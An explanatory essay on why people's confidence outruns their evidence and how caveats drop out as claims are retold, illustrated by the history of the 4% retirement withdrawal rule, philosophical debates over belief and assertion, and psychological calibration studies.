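# Confidence and evidence: why people mistake one for the other, and how false claims spread as a result

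## How certainty and evidence come apart

People often hold or state a claim more firmly than the evidence allows, and listeners often take that firmness as evidence. Someone who is surer than they should be, and sounds it, can convince a listener, who then passes on the conclusion without the doubts that first came with it. Philosophers ask how sure a person has to be in order to believe or know something, psychologists measure how well confidence tracks accuracy, and economists model what happens when people copy one another's conclusions. A familiar piece of advice about retirement spending illustrates most of what they study.

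### The 4% rule

Retired people who follow the "4% rule" withdraw 4% of their savings in the first year and the same sum, adjusted for inflation, in each later year, whatever the markets have done. A person with $500,000 takes $20,000 in the first year and, if prices rise by 3%, $20,600 in the next. People who follow the rule expect the money to last at least 30 years.

The number goes back to William Bengen, a financial planner in California. In *Determining Withdrawal Rates Using Historical Data*, Bengen (1994) cautioned planners against reasoning from averages, which he thought was an easy mistake to make. Averages don't show the order in which good and bad years arrive. A client who meets a crash and high inflation soon after retiring has to sell so much of the portfolio that too little remains to benefit from the recovery. So a client could not count on spending 5% a year indefinitely,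 even though a mix of 60% stocks and 40% bonds had earned about that much on average after inflation.

Bengen tested withdrawal rates against yearly figures for American stocks, Treasury notes and inflation from 1926 onward. He imagined 51 clients, one retiring on 1 January of each year from 1926 to 1976, with half their money in stocks and half in notes, and counted the years until the money ran out. At a 5% starting rate, clients who retired in the late 1960s or early 1970s might have had only about 20 years. At 4%, all 51 clients' money lasted at least 33 years, and 40 of them reached 50 years, where he stopped counting. At 4.25%, the worst case dropped to 28 years.

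Bengen's finding covered one country, two kinds of asset and one stretch of history, but it became a rule as people repeated it. More than 25 years later, he told the planning writer Michael Kitces, in *The creator of the 4 per cent rule and his own retirement*, that he did not think he had ever used the term "4 per cent rule". He attributed it to the media, who wanted something simple for their readers. He also said that he had data but no underlying theory, "so we can't use it to predict anything."

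*The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) reports experiments on what people leave out when they retell a forecast, and gives Bengen's rule as an example of lost caveats. According to Graeber, Noy and Roth, Bengen warned in his paper that his data were unrepresentative and dangerous to extrapolate from, and later said he was surprised at how quickly people dropped the caveats.

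The 1994 text is less cautious than that. Bengen hedged only briefly, writing that a 3% rate is absolutely safe "to the extent history is a guide" and that 4.25% could fail "were past conditions to repeat themselves". He also wrote that 4% "should be safe", that he counselled his own clients to withdraw no more than that, and that "the charts do not lie". He closed with an imagined scene from 2014 in which a planner who has used his method takes comfort that "regardless of what may come in the future, your clients will survive". In the next sentence, the planner has prepared clients only for the worst that has ever occurred, which is a much smaller promise. The story that the caveats were lost in retelling leaves out that Bengen himself had already gone part of the way from "it never failed in these data" to "it will not fail".

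Later evidence on the 4% rate is mixed. In *The 4-Percent Rule Was Never Failproof*, McQuarrie (2025) pointed out that Bengen's returns left out the costs that real investors pay. When he substituted the returns of actual American balanced funds (funds that hold both stocks and bonds), the 4% rate failed for five of 50 start dates, all in the 1960s, even before sales charges. A person who retired at 65 in 1966 would have run out of money at 88. McQuarrie also cited research showing that investors in markets outside the United States could not have sustained so high a rate.

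Bengen now thinks 4% is too low. According to The Daily Upside's *The Father of the 4% Rule Has New Ideas About Retirement Income*, he raised the figure to 4.5% in 2006 and 4.7% in 2021, after widening the range of assets. He told Bankrate that even the newer figure is the safe rate for the worst of roughly 400 historical scenarios, and that the average safe rate over the past century was about 7%. A retiree who hears only "4% is safe" doesn't learn that fees might make the plan fail, or that most past retirees could have spent much more.

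### Three steps, and the words for them

A claim goes through three steps as it spreads, and at any of them people's certainty can stop matching the evidence. First, someone judges from the evidence how confident to be. Next, a listener forms a belief based on how confident the speaker seems. The listener then retells the claim, and the next person hears a somewhat different message.

*Evidential support* is how strongly all the available evidence favours a claim. Bengen's charts support the claim that retirement savings will last 30 years at a 4% withdrawal rate. Evidence about fund costs and foreign markets weakens that support, even if a particular planner has never heard of it. Support is a property of the evidence, while credence and felt confidence describe a person's state of mind. *Credence* is how likely a person thinks a claim is to be true, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A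 planner who thinks a client has a nine in ten chance of not running out of money has a credence of 0.9 that the savings will last. *Felt confidence* is how sure a person feels about a claim, whether or not they say so. A planner may have no private doubts about the 4% figure while reminding the client that nothing is certain. Credence and felt confidence usually rise and fall together, but many people feel sure of things without having a number in mind.

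Two features of evidence are easy to confuse. Its *extremeness* is how one-sided it looks, and the *weight of evidence* is how much of it there is and how credible it is. Bengen's record, with 51 successes in 51 trials, is as extreme as a record can be, but it has much less weight. The figures covered 67 years, from 1926 to 1992, which is only enough for two 30-year retirements that don't overlap. Clients who retired in 1965 and 1966 lived through almost the same markets, so the second case adds little information to the first. For anyone who retired after 1963, the data ended before the 30 years were up, and Bengen filled in the missing years with projected returns. That includes those who retired in 1966, the worst start date, on which the whole result depends. The projection did little harm in this case. Using actual returns, McQuarrie gets 34 years for 1966, compared with Bengen's 33.

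In a simpler example, four heads in five coin tosses look more lopsided than 60 heads in 100, but the hundred tosses carry far more weight. The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky call extremeness "strength". That name can be confusing, because people usually call evidence strong when it supports a claim well, and very extreme evidence can give a claim little support.

People judge a speaker partly by *expressed confidence*, meaning how sure the person sounds, through words, numbers, tone or manner. "Four percent is safe" expresses more confidence than "four percent has not failed in the American data so far". Most clients will never check seventy years of market returns themselves, so they rely on the planner's words and manner. This is sensible as long as planners who know more also sound surer. But a planner may feel surer than the evidence allows and sincerely say so, or may have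 doubts and leave them out because a nervous client wants a plain answer.

*Reliability information* is whatever helps a listener judge how far to trust a claim, including its source, its evidence and the speaker's doubts. For the 4% rule, it would include the phrases "American data", "before fees", "worst start date" and "over 30 years", none of which fits into the rule's name. A reporter who drops them need not be overconfident, and may understand every qualification but cut them for length. People drop good evidence as easily as doubts when they retell a claim, and a listener who hears only the bare assertion may then trust a solid finding too little.

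Speakers and listeners can make mistakes about certainty independently of each other. A careful researcher whose confidence fits the evidence can still have an audience that hears more certainty than the researcher expressed. A badly overconfident researcher may do no damage if listeners know the person and discount the claims accordingly. People also spread false claims for reasons unrelated to certainty, such as finding them funny or alarming, or wanting to help their own side.

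### Being wrong and being too sure

Judging whether people are overconfident requires measuring their *calibration*, the match between the probabilities they state and the share of those claims that prove true. Finding confident people who turned out to be wrong isn't enough, because even a well-calibrated person will sometimes be wrong about a claim they were confident in.

Suppose someone is 80% confident in each of 20 claims. If the person is well calibrated, 16 of the claims should be true. If only 13 are true (65%), the person is overconfident by 15 percentage points. If 18 are true (90%), the person is underconfident by 10 points.

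In the well-calibrated case, four of the claims are still false. Those four don't show poor judgement, since 80% confidence means that about one claim in five will fail. Someone whose 80% claims always came true should have stated a higher number. Being wrong depends on the claim and the facts, while being too sure depends on how a person's confidence compares with the support they had for the claim, so either fault can occur without the other.

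McQuarrie's fund returns give examples of both. The 4% rate lasted 30 years for 45 of his 50 start dates, or nine in ten. A planner who told a client retiring in 1966 that the rate had a nine in ten chance of lasting 30 years would have been wrong about that client, but no more confident than the evidence allowed, by this record. If another planner had told a client retiring in 1970 that the plan could not fail, that planner would have been overconfident even though the prediction was right.

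A single wrong claim is rarely enough to show that someone is overconfident. Suppose two people each say they are 80% sure of their claims, but one is right 80% of the time and the other 65%. The first person's claims have a 20% chance of being false, and the second's have a 35% chance. An observer who thought either person equally likely to be speaking should, after hearing one false claim, put the chance that it was the overconfident one at 0.35 ÷ (0.20 + 0.35), or about 64%, a modest rise from 50%. Complete certainty is the exception, because one false claim is enough to show that a person who gave it 100% was too sure.

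Even 20 claims are a small sample for judging someone's calibration. If the claims are independent, a perfectly calibrated person who is 80% sure of each will get 13 or fewer right about 9% of the time by chance. If 130 out of 200 were true, the gap between confidence and accuracy would still be 15 points, but chance would no longer be a believable explanation. Anyone who judges a pundit, a doctor or a friend on two or three memorable errors has much less evidence than 20 claims provide.

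A good calibration score does not prove that a person weighed the evidence well. In a town where it rains on three days in ten, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, even without checking the day's weather conditions. Researchers still rely on calibration because they can count how many claims came true, but they can seldom measure how strongly the evidence supports an everyday claim.

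### What kind of evidence bears on each step

Three kinds of work address the first step, from evidence to felt confidence. Philosophers analyse what believing and knowing require, and so what a speaker commits to by saying "I believe" or "I know". Their analysis can establish that someone may believe a claim without being very confident in it, but not how often people are overconfident. Calibration tests can measure overconfidence, at least on the questions the researcher chose, though hard questions or noise in people's answers can produce a gap between confidence and accuracy that looks like poor judgement. In laboratory experiments, researchers give participants a small body of evidence, such as a run of coin tosses, and vary its extremeness and weight separately. Probability theory fixes the correct answer in these experiments, but they leave out most of the complications people face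 when they form opinions in ordinary life.

Research on listeners relies mainly on experiments that present the same advice more firmly or more hesitantly. If nothing else differs, any difference in how far listeners follow the advice must come from how it was delivered. These experiments are limited because participants usually meet the speaker only once, as a stranger, and can't check the claim or learn over the years which people tend to be right when they sound confident.

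To study repetition, researchers can have people retell a message and compare the original with the retold version. They can build mathematical models of people who copy one another, which show what could happen under stated assumptions but not how often it does. They can also trace real claims back through books, articles and citations. The 4% rule is a case of this last kind, with real consequences but no comparison group. Nobody can rerun the past thirty years with the caveats attached to see how much of the rule's success came from sounding certain and how much from being a short answer to a question that almost every retiree asks. Trials of remedies come closest to testing this directly. In these, a researcher changes how people state or pass on a claim, for instance by prompting them to include the doubts, and checks whether listeners' confidence moves closer to what the evidence supports.

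## What philosophers say about knowing and weakly believing

People can believe something without being sure of it. "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" is an ordinary remark, while "I know it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds contradictory. Philosophers have used contrasts like this to argue about how confident a person must be to believe a claim or to state it. If speakers and listeners apply different standards to the same sentence, listeners can take a claim to be more certain than the speaker meant.

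### How little it takes to believe

Philosophers who study knowledge usually treat belief as close to being sure. *Belief is Weak* (Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre, 2016) argues that the everyday notion is much weaker, and that thinking a claim is likely is enough to count as believing it.

Philosophers who argue that belief can be weak draw evidence from the way English speakers talk. *Assertion is Weak* (Mandelkern and Dorst, 2022) restates their argument with an office lottery of 2,000 tickets. Claire holds 500 of them, and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. If someone asks a colleague who will win, "I think Claire will win" is a natural answer, although the colleague's credence in it is only 1/4. It would be strange to say that Claire will probably win "but it's not as if I think she'll win". The sentence is no longer strange if "know" replaces "think".

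Negation also suggests that "believe" is a weak verb. People who hear "Mary doesn't believe it will rain" usually infer that Mary expects a dry day, but they don't infer this from "Mary isn't sure it will rain". In the first sentence, they apply the "not" to the rain rather than to the believing. Linguists call this neg-raising, and it is typical of weak verbs. For example, "John doesn't want to exercise" suggests that he wants to avoid exercise, but "John doesn't need to exercise" doesn't suggest that he needs to avoid it.

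Timothy Williamson, the best-known defender of a stronger notion of belief, regards neg-raising as only circumstantial evidence that belief is weak. Neg-raising occurs when people take "doesn't believe it will rain" to mean "believes it won't". In *Knowledge, Credence, and the Strength of Belief* (2020), Williamson points out that a person can be evenly torn between rain and no rain however weak the attitude is, so weakness alone can't explain neg-raising.

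Williamson accepts that people often use "believe" weakly but denies that they always do. A preacher who tells a congregation "You've got to believe that Jesus can save you" is asking them to do more than think it likely. People also say that someone thinks a team will win but doesn't "fully believe" it, which suggests that they have ordinary words for a stronger state. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, adds that several other everyday expressions for belief fail the tests of weakness that Hawthorne and his colleagues rely on.

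The lottery examples strongly suggest that "I believe" can express a mild preference for one answer, but the claim that it never expresses more is much less certain. Either way, someone who reads that "most experts believe" a claim learns little about how sure the experts are.

### May Lottie believe that her ticket will lose?

Lotteries are good test cases for theories of belief because anyone can work out the exact odds. In Williamson's example, Lottie holds one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery with a single winner. Before the draw, her credence that her ticket will lose is 0.9999. If belief is weak, she is obviously entitled to believe it will lose.

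Lottie may also believe that her ticket will lose under the *Lockean thesis*, named after John Locke, which holds that believing a claim is rational exactly when a high enough credence in it is rational. If the threshold is 0.95, her credence passes it, but so would the same credence about each of the other 9,999 tickets. She could then rationally believe that each ticket will lose, while knowing that one of them will win. If she may also combine these beliefs, she ends up believing that all the tickets will lose, which she knows is false. Philosophers call this the lottery paradox.

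A Lockean can reply that small risks add up, so Lottie should not combine her beliefs without limit. Her credence that 500 particular tickets will all lose is exactly 0.95, and with one more ticket it drops below the threshold. The reply is consistent and fits other cases, such as an author who stands by each sentence of a long book but expects the book to contain a mistake.

Claire's case shows that weak belief is not simply the Lockean thesis with a lower threshold, since no sensible threshold would be as low as 0.25. "Claire" is a good answer to "Who will win?" because every rival is far less likely to win. But if the question is "Will Claire win?", the same colleague should answer no, since Claire has a 3/4 chance of losing. Williamson makes the same point about a football league with many teams. "She thinks Claire will win" and "she thinks Claire won't win" can both be fair reports of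 the same state of mind, depending on which question the reporter is considering.

Williamson instead ties believing a claim outright to knowledge, as being disposed to treat the claim as if one knew it, chiefly by relying on it when deciding what to do. Williamson also defends, more tentatively, a *knowledge norm*, under which people should believe outright only what they know. Most epistemologists hold that Lottie doesn't know her ticket will lose, however long the odds, so under this norm she should not believe it outright. She may believe that its chance of losing is 0.9999, because she knows that.

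The difference affects what Lottie does with her ticket. If the prize is $1 million, the ticket is worth $100 on average. Someone who reasoned from the odds would keep it, while someone who reasoned from "this ticket will lose" would throw it away. Williamson imagines that the ticket then wins. Lottie would have been wrong if she had believed that it would lose, but she believed only that a loss was very likely, so she made no mistake.

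Credence and outright belief would still differ even if the Lockean threshold were raised to 1. If someone tosses a fair coin infinitely many times, the probability of at least one tail is 1, yet an unbroken run of heads remains possible. According to Williamson, a cautious person can have a credence of 1 that a tail will appear and still not rule out the run of heads.

Anyone who measures overconfidence has to decide which kind of belief to count. Three out of four weak beliefs, such as "I think Claire will win", could be false without anyone being overconfident. Outright beliefs are more worrying when false, because people act on them without planning for being wrong.

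### What a plain statement commits a speaker to

Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre think that stating a claim requires much more than believing it, something closer to complete confidence. Williamson's rule for assertion, far better known than his rule for belief, is that one should assert only what one knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* traces the idea to G. E. Moore, Max Black and Peter Unger, who held that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it. Strictly, this is a different claim from Williamson's, since it concerns what speakers convey rather than what they ought to do.

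Mandelkern and Dorst reject the rule and argue that people may assert whatever they weakly believe, sometimes with a credence below 0.5. In their recurring example, Liam's friend John is bringing takeaway food, and Liam's credence is 0.55 that John will choose Indian, 0.25 Chinese, 0.15 Thai and 0.05 Italian. If someone asks Liam what John will bring, "He'll bring Indian" is an unremarkable answer. They explain this as a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. "He'll bring some kind of food" is more likely to be true, but it doesn't help the person asking.

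Defenders of the knowledge rule note that people often reply to plain statements with "How do you know?" Anyone who asks this assumes that the speaker does know, which seems to show that the statement conveyed as much. Mandelkern and Dorst answer that the question isn't always appropriate. If Liam first says that he has no idea, and then, when pressed for his opinion, says that John will get Indian, nobody could sensibly ask how he knows. They also observe that "Are you sure?" is an ordinary response to a plain statement, while "Do you think that?" is a peculiar one. Their explanation is that listeners already assume the speaker believes the statement, so they have no reason to ask about belief, but they still have to find out whether the speaker is sure.

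This works well for guesses that a speaker has announced as guesses, but it does less to explain the ordinary case, in which the speaker has disclaimed nothing. Van Elswyk (2021), in *Representing knowledge*, notes that listeners often start treating the speaker as someone who knows only after hearing the plain sentence, and that something about the sentence must explain the change. Mandelkern and Dorst grant that in many settings people expect one another to say only what they know.

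The other main argument starts from a kind of sentence that Moore made famous, such as "It's raining, but I don't know that it's raining." The sentence isn't contradictory, since it can rain without the speaker knowing, but nobody can sensibly say it. Turri (2011), in *The Express Knowledge Account of Assertion*, sets out how the knowledge rule would explain this. To assert the sentence properly, a speaker would have to know both halves, but if they know that it is raining, the second half is false.

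Mandelkern and Dorst reply with an example from a game show. A contestant is asked when the Seven Years' War began and admits to knowing only that it was in the 1700s. The host insists on a guess, and the contestant says, "The war started in 1760." (It began in 1756.) Mandelkern and Dorst find nothing wrong with that answer, though everyone present knows that the contestant doesn't know. But "The war started in 1760, but I don't know whether it did" still sounds bad. A rule against asserting what you don't know can't explain the difference, because the contestant breaks it in both cases.

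They also find that an assertion sounds wrong when the speaker adds a much weaker admission of doubt, as in "John will bring Indian, but there's the tiniest chance that he won't." The same happens when someone tells a shopper that the squash is in aisle 4 but that they can't absolutely rule out every other possibility. To explain these examples in the same way, philosophers would need a rule that people may assert only what is absolutely certain. Under that rule, hardly anyone could properly tell the shopper where the squash is.

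Mandelkern and Dorst suggest instead that a speaker must act as if certain while making a statement, and may drop the act immediately afterwards. The contestant can say "The war started in 1760" and admit in the next sentence that it was only a guess. Orders seem to work similarly, since "Close the door! I don't know if you will" is odd even though people often give orders they doubt anyone will obey. Mandelkern and Dorst call this rule "epistemic posturing" and concede that they don't know why people would follow it.

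Van Elswyk proposes instead that a plain sentence contains a silent "I know" in its grammar. This would explain why adding "I believe" weakens a statement, while adding "I know" doesn't strengthen it. It would also explain Moore's sentence, in which the silent "I know" clashes with the spoken "I don't know". Mandelkern and Dorst object that the contestant's guess would then mean "I know that the war started in 1760", which would be absurd right after the contestant has denied knowing.

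Hedges are harder for Mandelkern and Dorst to explain. In *Hedging and the Norm of Belief*, van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle compare "The talk was about population ethics" with "The talk was about population ethics, I believe". The second is clearly weaker. If a plain statement committed a speaker only to believing it, adding "I believe" should change nothing. Mandelkern and Dorst explain the difference by saying that someone who says "I think" instead of "I know" suggests that they don't know, whereas a plain statement leaves open whether they do. But van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle point out that speakers can cancel this suggestion. "The talk was about population ethics, or so I think, at least" allows that the speaker may know, and it still sounds weaker than the plain sentence. This example favours the view that a plain statement commits the speaker to more than belief, at least when nobody has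 asked for a guess.

The same evidence counts against Williamson's rule that people should believe only what they know. Under that rule, a speaker who adds "I believe" to a claim takes on the same commitment as before, so the hedge is pointless. A defender of the rule can reply that "believe" has its weak sense in hedges. Van Elswyk and Willard-Kyle answer that if Anna says, "The talk was about ethics, I believe," others can report that Anna believes it, with no change in the word's meaning. This is good evidence against two separate meanings, but weaker evidence against Williamson's suggestion that the word has one meaning with a flexible standard, as "tall" does.

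### How certainty can rise without a lie

Suppose that Mandelkern and Dorst are right about speakers and van Elswyk is right about listeners. Liam, who is 55% confident that John will bring Indian food, tells Mark that John will. Mark assumes that Liam knows, becomes, say, 95% confident himself, and tells Ezra the same thing. Neither man has lied, but confidence has risen by 40 percentage points without any new evidence.

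Neither theory predicts this result by itself. The listener ends up more certain than the speaker when the speaker applies a looser standard than the listener assumes. If everyone obeyed the knowledge rule, Liam would have said "probably Indian". Mark would have taken Liam's answer as a guess if everyone treated plain statements as best guesses.

One of Mandelkern and Dorst's observations counts against the idea that listeners routinely hear certainty in plain statements. After speaking to Liam, Mark can naturally report that Liam *thinks* John will bring Indian, but it would be strange for him to report, on that basis alone, that Liam is *certain* of it. The observation isn't decisive, because people also think the things they know, and saying that Liam thinks it leaves open whether he knows it. Mandelkern and Dorst also note that Mark could naturally just say "John will bring Indian". Ezra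 then wouldn't learn that the claim came from Liam, or that Liam was guessing.

People are most likely to mistake a guess for knowledge when it moves from one setting to another. "Who do you think will win?" invites guesses, and a pundit who answers "Claire will win" has done nothing wrong. An editor who prints the answer without the question shows it to readers who expect a newspaper's staff to know what they report. Similarly, a financial planner might answer "What do you think I can spend?" with "Four percent", and the client might repeat it to a friend as an established figure.

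Listeners can also mistake a spokesperson's statement for the spokesperson's own belief. Van Elswyk borrows Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a railway announcer who has to announce a train that he doesn't believe will come. The announcer can add "Personally, I do not believe that" without contradiction, because the announcement gives the railway's position. Most people who speak for an institution add no such disclaimer, and a listener who takes their words as a second opinion will count a single source twice.

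Following the knowledge rule would not prevent all of this, because overconfident speakers sincerely take themselves to know things that they don't.

These arguments show how certainty could rise, but not how often it does. They rely on philosophers' judgements about which sentences sound acceptable, and philosophers disagree. Some think the contestant should have said "My guess is 1760", for example. Williamson warns that such judgements depend on quick mental shortcuts that work well enough in daily life but sometimes mislead. Even if philosophers agreed, we still wouldn't know how many people state a claim without hedging when their credence is 0.55, or how much their listeners' credence changes.

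Researchers have also asked members of the public what a person in a story should say, with conflicting results. *Truth, Fallibility, and Justification* describes one series of studies in which participants tended to judge that people should assert things that were false. Follow-up studies traced this to a flaw in the design, and once the flaw was fixed, participants again favoured a rule that requires truth. These studies are about the rules people endorse, which people often fail to follow.

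### What a credence leaves out

If Liam gave his credence as a number, Mark would know how sure Liam was, but he still would not know how much evidence that credence was based on.

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the argument for it. New evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight, because the conclusion then rests on more evidence. He compared an urn known to hold equal numbers of black and white balls with one whose proportions of black and white are unknown. The probability of drawing a white ball is 1/2 for both, but the judgement about the first urn has more weight. Keynes admitted that he was unsure how important this was.

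*How Probabilities Reflect Evidence* (2005), by the philosopher James Joyce, takes up the distinction between the balance of the evidence, meaning how decisively it favours a claim, and its weight. The balance determines the credence, while the weight mainly affects how steady the credence stays when new evidence arrives.

Coin tosses make the difference easy to calculate. Imagine a coin that may be bent, and suppose that at the outset every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, is equally likely. Ana has seen no tosses. Ben has seen 1,000, of which 500 came up heads. For anyone who starts from that assumption and then sees *h* heads in *n* tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

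(*h* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2).

Ana's credence in heads on the next toss is 1/2, and Ben's is 501/1,002, which is also 1/2. Both then watch the coin come up heads ten times in a row. Ana's credence rises to 11/12, or about 0.92, and Ben's rises to 511/1,012, or about 0.505.

Before those ten tosses, Ana and Ben would have accepted the same bets on a single toss, but different bets on two tosses. Ana's credence that the next two tosses would both be heads was 1/3, because a first head would have been a sign that the coin favours heads. Ben's was barely above 1/4. So probability theory can represent weight, but only through a person's other credences and how those would change, not through the single number the person reports for one claim.

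The weight of people's evidence affects whether they should look for more. Before making a large bet, Ana should watch a few tosses if she can, while Ben would learn almost nothing from them. A listener who hears "fifty-fifty" from both can't tell which of them should look further. Psychologists have found that people often don't allow for weight when deciding how confident to be.

Weight of evidence is also not enough to turn a high credence into knowledge. Lottie knows exactly how many tickets there are and that the draw is fair, so few credences are better supported than her 0.9999 credence that her ticket will lose. Most epistemologists would still deny that she knows it will lose.

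## Studies that compare people's confidence with their accuracy

Psychologists run calibration tests to find out how often people are too sure of something. Since the 1970s, these tests have usually found that people's confidence exceeds their accuracy. The size of the gap depends heavily on which questions the researchers choose and how they ask about confidence, and a few groups show no gap or are underconfident.

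### Wrong at odds of a million to one

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published the best-known early tests in *Knowing with Certainty* (1977). Their first experiment asked general-knowledge questions in four formats. Some people completed a sentence such as "Absinthe is a ..." and gave the probability that their answer was right. Others gave the probability that a single claim was true, for instance that absinthe is a precious stone. A third group chose between "precious stone" and "liqueur" and gave a probability between 50% and 100% that they were right. The rest saw both options and gave a probability from 0% to 100% that a particular one was correct. When people said they were certain, they were right only about 72% to 83% of the time, depending on the format.

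A percentage scale gives people little room to show degrees of near-certainty, so in the second experiment people stated odds instead. They judged which of two causes of death was more common in the United States and gave the odds that they had chosen correctly. Someone who gives odds of 100:1 should be right about 99% of the time. People who gave those odds were right 73% of the time, and at odds of 1,000,000:1 they were right 90% of the time.

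In the third experiment, people were still wrong several times in a hundred when they gave odds of a million to one, even though they had first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and how to match them to one's accuracy. Misunderstanding such large odds may not, then, fully explain their errors.

Finally, the researchers tested whether people meant the odds they gave by offering them a bet on every answer to which they had given odds of 50:1 or more. The player would pay a dollar for each of these answers that was wrong. For each answer, right or wrong, the experimenter would draw a chip from a bag of 100 white and 2 red chips, and pay the player a dollar if it was red. The bet is fair to anyone whose 50:1 answers are wrong one time in 51, and it favours anyone who does better. But a player who had given such odds on 20 answers and got 5 wrong would pay $5 and could expect to win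 back about 39 cents. Most people agreed to play, so they evidently believed their odds enough to risk a few dollars.

### Three meanings of "overconfidence"

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) separates three mistakes that researchers had all called "overconfidence". *Overestimation* is thinking one's performance was better than it was, such as believing one got five quiz questions right after getting three. *Overplacement* is wrongly thinking one did better than other people. *Overprecision* is being surer of one's answers than one's accuracy warrants. Overprecision matters most for the spread of false claims because it concerns what people believe about the world rather than about themselves.

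A person can make one of these mistakes and the opposite of another. On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own scores but think they did worse than others. In one experiment that Moore and Healy cite, students put their chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon at only 6% on average. On easy tasks, people tend to underestimate their scores but rank themselves too high.

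Moore and Healy explain this by people's limited knowledge of their own and others' scores, without assuming vanity. Suppose everyone expects to score about 5 on a ten-question quiz, but the quiz turns out to be hard and everyone scores 2. Nobody knows their exact score, so a sensible person guesses somewhere between their earlier expectation and their impression of having done badly, say 3.5. They know even less about how others did, so their guess for others stays closer to 5, at perhaps 4.25. They have overestimated their own score by 1.5 points and still believe they did worse than average. If everyone had scored 8, the same reasoning would give 6.5 for themselves and 5.75 for others, so they would underestimate their own score and believe they did better than average.

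Two-choice questions can't separate overestimation from overprecision, because a person who is too sure that absinthe is a liqueur is also too sure of having answered correctly. Range questions give a cleaner measure of overprecision. For example, a researcher might ask for a range that the person is 90% sure contains the length of the Nile. Drawing on experiments by Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman (2004), among others, Moore and Healy report that such ranges contain the right answer less than half the time. Part of the shortfall arises because people vary haphazardly in how wide they make their ranges, but most of it arises because the ranges are consistently too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should be.

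Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found in *Subjective Probability Intervals* that overconfidence almost disappeared when people were given a range and estimated how likely it was to contain the answer, instead of producing the range themselves. Hansson, Juslin and Winman later proposed in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* that people call a few similar cases to mind and treat them as typical of all the rest. A few cases give a fair idea of how many cities have more than a million people, but they understate how much city populations vary, because the extremes are rare and probably won't come to mind.

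If the remembered cases are a random sample of *n* cases, the chance that the next case falls between the smallest and the largest is (*n* − 1) ÷ (*n* + 1). With four remembered cities this is 60%, and a person would need 19 to reach 90%. Someone who thinks of four cities and feels nearly certain that the next one falls within their range would be badly overconfident, even with no wish to seem knowledgeable.

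### Quiz questions are not a fair sample

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) argued in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that the sort of questions quiz writers like had produced much of the overconfidence that psychologists were finding. One example is whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong.

According to their theory, people who can't recall an answer look for a clue that has usually worked before, and their confidence matches how often it has been right. A German asked which of two cities is larger might consider which has a team in the top football league. In West Germany at the time, when only one of two large cities had such a team, that city was the larger one 91% of the time. Anyone who relied on this clue and felt 91% sure would be well calibrated over all such pairs, but would look overconfident if a quiz writer had chosen the pairs for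 which the clue fails.

Gigerenzer and his colleagues tested this on 80 students in Konstanz. They drew 25 cities at random from the 65 in West Germany with more than 100,000 inhabitants, and asked which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study, such as whether someone invented the zip before or after 1920. On the general-knowledge questions, their average confidence was 66.7%, but they got only 52.9% right. On the city pairs, their average confidence was 70.8% and they got 71.7% right. In a second experiment, with 97 new students and a new random draw of cities, confidence and accuracy differed by 2.8 points on the cities and about 15 on general knowledge.

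The students were also much more realistic about their totals than about single answers. After the 50 general-knowledge questions, they guessed how many they got right and were off by only about one on average. On the questions about cities, they guessed about nine too few in every 50. Gigerenzer and colleagues think that a question about a total makes people think of how they usually do in quizzes, which they know are tricky, while a question about a single answer makes them think of cities. In the second experiment, 67 students estimated that some of the answers they had called 100% certain were wrong. Most explained that they were certain of each answer but knew a few would be wrong and couldn't tell which.

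The experiments show that people can be well calibrated, on average, when nobody has picked the questions to be hard. They are weaker evidence about why people are overconfident on picked questions. When the researchers selected 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, the overconfidence returned. The researchers took this as proof that selection, not subject matter, caused it. But the same result would appear if people failed to lower their confidence enough on hard questions, however those questions were chosen.

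The claims that people argue about in ordinary life are not a random sample either. People ask for opinions, and disagree, mostly when the usual clues conflict or mislead. A test of difficult questions might therefore be a fair guide to how people do on the claims that matter, even if it exaggerates how overconfident they are in general.

### What random error can produce

The other main objection is statistical. People usually become more overconfident as questions get harder, and they are often underconfident on very easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the *hard-easy effect*. In *Simultaneous Over- and Underconfidence* (1994), Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed that much of this pattern can come from random error in people's judgements, even if people have no general tendency to be too sure.

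Suppose a person answers two-choice questions, and their stated confidence is, at random, 10 points too high or 10 points too low. The scale runs from 50% to 100%, and a figure that would fall outside it becomes the nearest end. On questions about which the person knows nothing, the right figure is 50%. They say 60% half the time and 50% the other half, so they average 55% and look overconfident by 5 points. On questions the person can't get wrong, the right figure is 100%. They say 90% half the time and 100% the other half, so they look underconfident by 5 points. When the right figure is in the middle of the scale, the errors cancel out.

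Random error also distorts results when researchers group answers by confidence, as they do in most calibration studies. Suppose someone has a 90% chance of being right on 100 questions and a 70% chance on another 100, but mistakes one kind for the other a quarter of the time. Of the 100 answers they call 90% certain, 75 have a 90% chance of being right and 25 have a 70% chance, so about 85 will be right. Of the 100 they call 70% certain, about 75 will be right. The person seems overconfident when they say 90% and underconfident when they say 70%, although their average confidence and average accuracy are both 80%. The Konstanz students showed much the same pattern on the random city pairs. Their average confidence matched their average accuracy, but the answers they called 100% certain were right only 90.8% of the time.

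Neither objection fully explains some of the more extreme results. At odds of 100:1, people were right only 73% of the time. If careless slips were the whole explanation, and people had no better than an even chance of being right when they slipped, more than half of their 100:1 answers would have to be guesses mistakenly marked as near-certain. At a million to one, the share would be one in five. Misleading questions could lower those shares, but slips on that scale would be hard to distinguish from poor judgement. Random error also doesn't account for most of the narrowness of people's ranges.

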